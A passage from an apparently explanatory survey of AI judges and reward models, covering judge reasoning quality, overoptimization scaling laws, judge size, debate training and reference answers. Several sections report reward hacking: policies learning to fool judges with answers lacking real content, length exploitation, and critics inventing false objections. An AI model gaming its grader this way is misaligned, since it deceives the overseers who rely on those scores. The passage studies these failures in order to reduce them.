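A judge can also do well on a benchmark by relying on features that usually accompany quality. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of a user who says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold. A judge that prefers the first answer because of its bullet points is marked correct, but in training it would reward a policy for adding bullet points to cold answers.

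Lai and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B, a general model, with RRM-32B, a specialised judge more than twice its size. Both explain their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. The last two columns show how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the real difference between the answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
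|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two almost equally accurate judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards from their judges. The one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's faulty reasons, which the policy could exploit.

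Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. The comparison shows that two judges with nearly equal scores on three benchmarks can still differ enough to ruin a policy. It doesn't show that a larger judge is worse, because the two judges differ in training as well as size.

The measure of wrong reasons depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons, usually with the better answer already labelled, and then checked whether each judge's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues compared its checks with those of human annotators. A judge could still fail for giving a valid reason that differed from the reference. Gemini's own rate of wrong reasons, 2% to 6%, is probably too low because its reasons were compared with references it had written itself.

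On this measure, leading commercial models did much better than small open ones. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 12% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 45% for Qwen3-4B without it. Size predicted performance less reliably among open models. GPT-OSS-120B had a rate of 38%, slightly worse than the 35% for a Qwen3-4B version that reasons at length.

### Training a judge on its reasons

As a remedy, Lai and colleagues propose rewarding a judge during training only if both its verdict and its reasons are right. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares the judge's reasons with the reference. They compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards any correct verdict, and then used each version of the judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. That policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training. The table's figures for accuracy and wrong reasons are for HelpSteer3.

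| Judge | What its training rewards | Accuracy | Wrong reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No extra training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | No extra training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

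Ordinary training made the 14B judge more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy hardly improved. When the judges were also trained on reasons, the policy scored about 2 points higher than with ordinary training, at both judge sizes. These comparisons are more informative than the one with RRM-32B because all six judges share a lineage with the policy.

The 14B judge produced a better policy than the 8B judge under every recipe, by 1.0 to 2.0 points. But the 8B judge trained on verdicts and reasons did about as well as the 14B judge trained on verdicts alone.

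Nearly all of the policies' improvement was on tests of general conversation. With the best judge, the score on WildBench, a test made from real users' requests, rose from 72.8 to 92.6, while scores in mathematics, science and coding fell slightly. AI judges grade the conversation tests, so part of the gain may reflect such judges' preferences.

Lai and colleagues report that the share of a judge's verdicts with both the right choice and the right reasons correlates with the policy's average at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlates at only 0.22 to 0.38. Most of this gap comes from the collapsed policy trained with RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the correlations across the six judges in the table are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The stricter measure is still the better predictor, but accuracy was also a fair one among similar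 judges from one family.

### True-or-false verdicts and ratings

The form of a judge's verdict can affect training even when the judge stays the same. Zhang and colleagues had judges check answers against each criterion in a question's rubric, either with a true-or-false verdict or with a rating from 0 to 10. With true-or-false verdicts, the answer's reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria it meets / total of the positive weights.

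The study used GRPO, with eight answers to each question, to train two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each policy was evaluated on two medical tests and two science tests.

Ratings produced a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did better in seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when it gave ratings than when it gave verdicts. Its overall accuracy and true positive rate, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, were lower in all four settings tested, and its true negative rate was lower in three.

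Zhang and colleagues think ratings help because they produce fewer ties. Suppose six of the eight answers earn a reward of 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied, and GRPO can't train the policy to prefer the best of the six tied answers. If one answer mentions a drug's side effects in passing and another explains them fully, both may pass a true-or-false check, but a rating can give them different scores. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. In seven of them, ratings also reduced the share of groups in which every answer had the same reward.

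The benefit was small. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings raised scores by 1.1 points out of 100 on average, and several individual differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. AI models supplied both the reference verdicts and the final grades, so the study can't show whether people would prefer the resulting policies.

Replacing the judge had an effect of similar size. Policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge were better than those trained with Qwen2.5-3B in 15 of 16 matched comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points with true-or-false verdicts and 1.9 with ratings. This supports using a stronger judge, but the final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B and may share its preferences.

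Two other format choices mattered mainly for the smaller judge. Qwen2.5-3B trained the best policies, or tied for best, in all eight comparisons when it gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. Checking all the criteria in one call takes less compute than checking them one by one, but it made Qwen2.5-3B more lenient, especially towards criteria early in the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Across both judges, checking all the criteria together gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

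## Stronger judges when a model is trained to please them

A model trained on a judge's scores drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the judge's score rises but real quality stays flat or falls. Larger and more accurate judges often slow reward hacking, but studies from 2022 to 2026 show they don't reliably prevent it.

### How a nearly perfect judge can fail

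Suppose a policy gives right answers 50% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 49.9% of the time and one unusual kind of wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The judge scores them 1, 0 and 1.2, respectively. In a test on 1,000 of the policy's answers, the judge would misjudge about one, so its accuracy would be 99.9%.

A simple model of training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(*η* × score), where *η* represents the amount of training, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%.

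| Amount of training (*η*) | Right answers | Overrated wrong answers | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | 1.09 |
| 50 | 2% | 98% | 1.20 |

At first the policy improves, because training removes the ordinary wrong answers. But the judge gives the overrated answers the highest score, so the policy writes them more and more often until they replace the right ones. The average score the judge gives rises throughout. The judge is still 99.9% accurate on the original 1,000 answers, but about 2% on the answers the policy now writes.

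Real training is less predictable, because it can reinforce an answer that the judge overrates only after the policy produces one. A short run may end before that happens.

### Larger reward models in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a gold-standard judge, a stronger model whose verdicts an experiment treats as the truth. This judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained a policy with each one.

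The gold-standard score first rose and then fell, and it closely followed the formula

gold-standard score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × ln *d*).

Here *d* is the distance between the current policy and the starting policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. *α* was about the same for reward models of every size, but *β* was smaller for larger ones. The formula's slope is zero at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), where the score peaks at *β* × *d*. If *α* is 1, for example, lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the peak score from 1.4 to 1.8. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the score starts to fall, but the score eventually falls for any *β* above zero.

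Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Training a new reward model on fresh answers should delay the fall. If a developer does this at *k* evenly spaced stages and *β* stays the same, the formula predicts a gain of *β* × *d* × ln *k* in the final score.

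*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall when policies learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Equal agreement, opposite results

In 2026, Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used a similar design with language models as judges. Their gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9 across a broad mix of requests. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these examples. Some gave only a score, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 GRPO steps.

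The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies trained with them eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores for every policy rose and then fell steeply. Larger judges delayed the fall and led to a higher peak, as in 2022, but none prevented the fall. With the 14B judge, the researchers also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and none of them prevented it either.

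Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, then had reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to GPT-OSS-120B's. The others had only the reinforcement learning. The table compares both kinds with the largest non-reasoning judge. Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was measured on 738 test answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
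|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, shown a rubric | Scores | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | Imitation, then reinforcement | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement only | 85.10 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement only | 85.99 | Rose, then fell |

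Two judges had nearly the same agreement with GPT-OSS-120B (85.94 and 85.99) but led to opposite results, with the better result coming from the smaller judge. The 14B judge had higher agreement than either of them, but the scores of the policies trained with it still fell.

The apparent success was reward hacking, because the policies had learned to write answers that GPT-OSS-120B overrated and that also misled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark.

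The high scores therefore don't show that reasoning judges train better policies. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning to train policies that the gold-standard judge scores highly. One likely reason is that a judge that learns to reason like GPT-OSS-120B also picks up its weaknesses. The two will tend to overrate the same answers, so a policy that fools one will often fool the other. A judge trained only on scores probably has more weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120B doesn't share, so GPT-OSS-120B can detect answers that exploit them. If so, a developer shouldn't test a policy with the model that taught its judge. Even a separate AI judge may not be enough, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

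Three 8B judges learned to imitate reasoning that averaged about 43, 200 and 980 tokens. Longer reasoning also generally led to higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B for the policies, though the same doubt applies to this result.

### Accurate verifiers that fail in training

Huang and colleagues tested whether mathematics verifiers that see the reference answer remain reliable when used to train a model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0% on six mathematics tests before training and 55.0% after training with a hand-written program checking its answers. When a general language model with 1.5 billion parameters also reviewed the answers that the program rejected, the average rose to 57.3%.

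The researchers then fine-tuned the reviewer, and it improved on a fixed test. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the program had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. In training, however, it did worse than before. After about 450 steps, the rewards it gave jumped, but GPT-4o's checks of the same answers showed no such improvement. The policy had learned to produce some answers that the reviewer accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The policy's best average was 55.6%, barely better than with the program alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

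The paper also tested verifiers on 13 kinds of wrong answers designed to fool them, based on 471 problems. Larger general models were usually harder to fool, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of these answers on average. But Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a specialised model of the same size, accepted 12.0%. Two much smaller fine-tuned xVerify models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, output a verdict without any reasoning and accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six kinds in the main results.

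The policy's accuracy also didn't collapse when it was trained with the 3B xVerify model, whose rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that text in an answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which a verifier that gives only a verdict doesn't have. Judges without reasoning were no safer in Liu and colleagues' study, but those judges had to assess open-ended answers without a reference. Leaving out the reasoning may be safe only when the task is as simple as matching two answers.

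### School mathematics without the answers

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied judges that don't see a reference answer. It used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school word problems. Each of the eight judges, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read a problem and a solution and said whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes". Some judges were paired with only one policy, so there were 12 pairings.

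To compare judges, Wang set a threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. The fooled share is the increase in accepted wrong answers as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

fooled share = (wrong answers accepted later − wrong answers accepted at the start) / (1 − wrong answers accepted at the start).

When Qwen2.5-7B judged the 0.5B policy, it accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later. The fooled share is this 31-point increase divided by the 84% of wrong answers it rejected at the start, or 37%.

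The next table shows seven of the pairings. The judge's acceptance and the policy's accuracy come from 200 problems that the policy didn't train on, before training and after 150 steps. The fooled share is the average over training steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Judge accepts | Truly correct | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
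| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 67% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 41% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing, and it fell sharply with weak judges.

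Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the solution.

As a control, Wang trained both policies with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve with the judges may have had more to do with the short training run. The short run doesn't explain why its accuracy fell to 9% with the weakest Qwen2.5 judge.

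Within each model family, the policy fooled larger judges less often. From smallest to largest, the 0.5B policy fooled the three Qwen2.5 judges 98%, 82% and 37% of the time, the two Llama judges 83% and 67%, and the two OLMo judges 99% and 85%. The two Llama judges come from different releases, as do the two OLMo judges, so size may not be the only cause.

Across families, a judge's size was a poor guide to how easily it was fooled. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled share was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Before training, these judges had looked fairly similar, with an 89%, 84% and 83% chance, respectively, of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one.

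### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about why some judges fail sooner or more completely than others. Some think the judge's own quality matters most, because a poor judge has more errors to exploit. Others think the judge's lead over the policy matters most, because a capable policy finds errors that a weaker one would miss. Developers can keep using a good judge as policies improve if the first view is right, but they need a stronger judge for every stronger policy if the second is.

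Wang measured the judge's quality as the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, and defined its lead as

lead = logit(judge's quality) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). Before most of the runs, he chose two pairs of pairings in which the better judge had the smaller lead, because it faced the stronger policy.

| Judge and policy | Judge's quality | Judge's lead | Steps to a 30% fooled share | Fooled share, steps 101–150 |
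|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 0.5B policy | 0.84 | 2.40 | 17 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1.5B policy | 0.87 | 1.49 | 45 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.5B policy | 0.74 | 1.76 | 14 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 1.5B policy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 23 | 65% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely. This is evidence that quality matters more than the size of the lead, at least when the judge is larger than the policy.

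Across all 12 pairings, the fooled share correlated at −0.69 with the judge's quality and at −0.30 with its lead. Quality looks like the better predictor, but the two correlations could be equal, since the 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

The main obstacle is that there were only two policies. They started with accuracies of 33% and 61%, so the lead is logit(quality) + 0.71 for every judge of the smaller policy and logit(quality) − 0.45 for every judge of the larger one. Among judges of the same policy, lead and quality therefore give the same ranking. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the explanations, and adding more judges wouldn't change that. A better test would need many policies with a wide range of ability.

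The pairings also barely cover judges weaker than the policy, the case that matters most for supervising new models. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%). Its fooled share was 98%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had reached 97% with the same policy, so the share had almost no room to rise as the judge's lead over the policy shrank.

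Other studies give mixed evidence on how much the policy's ability matters. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters exploited a reward model to about the same extent, which supports the view that the judge's quality matters most, though they too tested only two policies. Huang and colleagues found their general 1.5B verifier easy to fool in direct tests, but it held up in training. They suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the verifier's weaknesses. If so, the policy's ability matters as well.

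Accuracy measured before training also appears to be a better guide to how well a judge works in training in Wang's results than in those of Liu and colleagues or Huang and colleagues. This may be because Wang used general models without fine-tuning. In the other two studies, fine-tuning improved judges' results on a fixed test but did not make the judges reliable in training. Wang limits his conclusion about quality to judges that haven't been fine-tuned.

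### Larger judges for creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the strongest support for using large judges in training. The paper varied the size of both the judge and the policy, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The task was creative writing, which has no right answers. The judge chose between the policy's latest answers, and the policy learned from these choices through DPO. A fixed 32B judge then compared the trained policies with one another.

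Larger judges trained substantially better policies, and the benefit continued even when the judge was larger than the policy. According to Wang's summary of a 2025 version of the study, the judge's size was the most decisive factor. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has some reason to spend more of it on the judge. But enlarging the judge while keeping the policy the same both improves the judge and widens its lead over the policy, so this finding alone doesn't settle the dispute.

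More accurate judges didn't always train better policies. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that only gave an answer, but the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier version of a reasoning judge also sometimes trained a better policy than a later, more accurate one.

This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' study, in which reasoning judges produced high scores. The judges' training may explain the difference. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when trained only that way. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different tasks and gold-standard judges.

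The 32B judge is also an AI model, and policies can learn to fool AI judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall. The benefit of training against a larger judge is therefore well supported when measured by one gold-standard judge, but we don't know whether human readers would prefer the same policies.

### Adding a critic to the training

When no stronger judge is available, a developer can try to help a weak one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this by adding a second player that argues against each solution. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the problems resembled those of a difficult American school mathematics contest. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had fixed weights and didn't see the reference answers. It could solve about 67% of the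 problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

With the judge alone, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. As the solutions changed, the judge also checked them less carefully, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model plays both solver and critic. The solver writes a solution, the critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles, so the critic can get better at exposing errors as the solver gets better at hiding them.

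Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near its peak. Training with the true answers as the reward reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only about two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

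The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy then learned to fool the judge sooner. Debate still helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. The reply did not help the normal judge.

Weakening the judge reduced both its quality and its lead over the policy, so this experiment can't show which reduction caused the faster failure. It does show that changing the training procedure can partly make up for a judge's weakness.

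The critic can hack the judge too. In early tests, it learned to write very long arguments and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic still often invented faults, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

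Other remedies did worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy learned to fool it faster. Asking the solver to number its steps lowered peak accuracy. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

Debate also takes longer to reach its peak, because only half of each training batch improves the solver and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter. They tested debate only on problems with a checkable final answer. On questions of taste or judgment, the critic may have no definite error to point to, and the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

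## What the judge is shown compared with how large it is

Besides the answer, a developer can show the judge a critic's objections, the documents the answer is based on, the instructions the answer had to follow, or a known correct answer. Several studies have compared the benefit of this material with the benefit of using a more capable judge.

### Three judges with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed what a judge was shown but kept the judge and the rest of its prompt the same. They used seven public datasets, including news summaries, translations, factual questions and school mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the judging, and they also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the datasets. The developers don't publish these models' sizes, but Opus costs about 17 times as much as Gemini Flash for the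 text it reads and 10 times as much for the text it writes.

In one case, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

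The table gives the range of scores across the three judges. The first test has 1,100 claims, each of which a document either supports or doesn't. The second has 300 answers from assistants, in which people had marked the errors. F1 combines the share of marked errors that a judge finds with the share of its error reports that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Without the source | With the source |
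|---|---|---|
| Claims (balanced accuracy) | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| Assistants' answers (F1) | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |

On the claims, replacing the judge changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.022, while the worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by 0.188. On the assistants' answers, too, every judge with the source beat every judge without it. But the judges' scores on those answers had a range of 0.14 with the source and 0.03 without it, so the choice of judge mattered more when the judges had the source.

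These tests favour finding that what a judge is shown matters more than its ability, because an answer counted as wrong if it conflicted with a document, and a judge can't detect a conflict with a document it hasn't read. In mathematics, the problem usually contains everything needed, and a stronger judge can work out the answer. Also, none of the three judges is very weak. The results show that a better judge doesn't make up for a missing document, but they don't show that a judge's ability matters little.

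Showing the judge the source did not always help much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. For translations from English into two other languages, showing the judge the original text reduced the share of errors it found by 7 to 11 percentage points.

The judge made more false complaints with the wrong source than with none. It averaged 7.5 per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source of similar length that belonged to another question. A short extract could work almost as well as the whole document. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text and made slightly more false complaints.

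All three researchers work for the company Hosho, and one of the evaluation tools in the study is their own. To guard against bias, they wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs, tested 81 of them and reported that only 32 met the thresholds they had set. But they kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, and they had already seen some of the news-summary results before writing the predictions about them. The large differences in the table are the most trustworthy results because they are based on public human labels and hold for all three judges.

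### Feedback that made answers worse

Kumar and colleagues also sent complaints from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, back to the model that had written the answer and asked it to revise. Programs then scored the revisions on three tasks: meeting checkable requirements such as a length limit, answering factual questions, and solving school mathematics problems.

| Feedback | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Mathematics correct |
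|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A program's report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the first task, the judge without the material did far more harm than telling the model to revise without feedback. The judge's complaints led the model to fix 90 requirements it had missed and break 331 it had met. When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a separate test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

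The judge in that test had not seen the user's request. In a more realistic version, it saw the request but not the requirements, as if a developer had put those in separate standing instructions. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8.0 points, whereas an instruction to revise raised it by 5.9 points on the same 300 answers. On factual questions, where the judge lacked only the supporting facts, its feedback was about as harmful as the instruction to revise, so the judge may not have caused that loss.

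The choice of judge mattered too. Without the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the answers worse on all three tasks. With the material, it improved them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, while Gemini's feedback raised scores by only 1.3 points on factual questions and lowered them by 2.0 in mathematics.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A reference answer can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers.

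Five of the six models then acted as judges. The table shows their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) when they chose between a right and a wrong answer. The researchers split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert's reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: expert's reference |
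|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly itself. The expert's reference restored most of the agreement on those same questions, so most of the drop came from a lack of knowledge rather than from the questions being harder to judge. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. With a correct reference, the judge no longer has to compare the answer with its own wrong solution.

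A weaker judge with a good reference answer can outperform a stronger judge without one. Krumdick and colleagues found this when they compared Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on the same set of answers. When judging answers one at a time, Qwen with the expert's reference had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.56 on those it had got wrong. GPT-4o without a reference had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on those it had got wrong.

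Ability still mattered when both judges had the reference: GPT-4o agreed with the experts more than Qwen did in all four comparisons. Laddha and colleagues' small judges also differed widely in accuracy, although all of them had the reference answer. The five judges in *No Free Labels* are old by now, and a judge from late 2026 would probably need the references less often because it could answer more of the finance questions itself.

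A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for a verified reference. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference on questions it had got wrong, its kappa for pairs fell from 0.30 to 0.16. Kumar and colleagues saw a possible sign of the same problem when the judge had no reference. On one set of factual questions, a judge without the supporting facts rejected 20% of correct answers when it read only the answer, but 54% when it also read the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and compare the given answer with it, though the two prompts were also worded differently.

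### Wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa across the judges was 0.69 with an expert's reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when people had changed the expert's reference to make it wrong. An AI model can therefore write the references, but someone needs to check them. Writing and checking each finance question and its reference took about an hour.

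References can also be wrong by accident. GPT-4 wrote the references that MT-Bench provides for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these 40 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Experts' reference solutions can be incomplete too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists contributed with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right. After the final runs, the researchers found that two questions left a convention open, so more than one answer was defensible. Their answer key allows for the conventions the solvers used, but they warn that other ambiguities may remain.

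Errors in an answer key matter more as solvers improve. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong and no solver gives the same wrong answer as the key. If a solver is right half the time, only about 4% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the solver is right 98% of the time, about two-thirds are. At that accuracy, a disagreement with the reference is a reason to check both the answer and the reference.

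### One good answer among many

A reference can mislead a judge even when it is correct. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a source, a reference answer, both or neither. The table shows its balanced accuracy in each case.

| Material | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

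For news summaries, giving the judge a correct, human-written summary along with the article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both. Good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the judge apparently treated a true sentence as unsupported if the human-written summary left that fact out. Matching the reference answer was a good test for the factual questions because each had only one correct answer. The experiment used one judge and one dataset of each kind, but three runs gave nearly the same results.

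*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in judging AI agents. When an agent calls software, it must fill in values such as a date or an account number, and the judge decides whether they are right. A separate model first worked out the right value from the agent's full history, and the judge then used that value as a reference. This improved all six judges across three benchmarks. On one benchmark, even an 8B model's references helped a 27B judge. But when several values are acceptable, a single reference can lead the judge to reject the others.

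### Debate about a text the judge can't read

Often, nobody has a reference answer, and the source is too long or too technical for the judge. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than finding the truth unaided.

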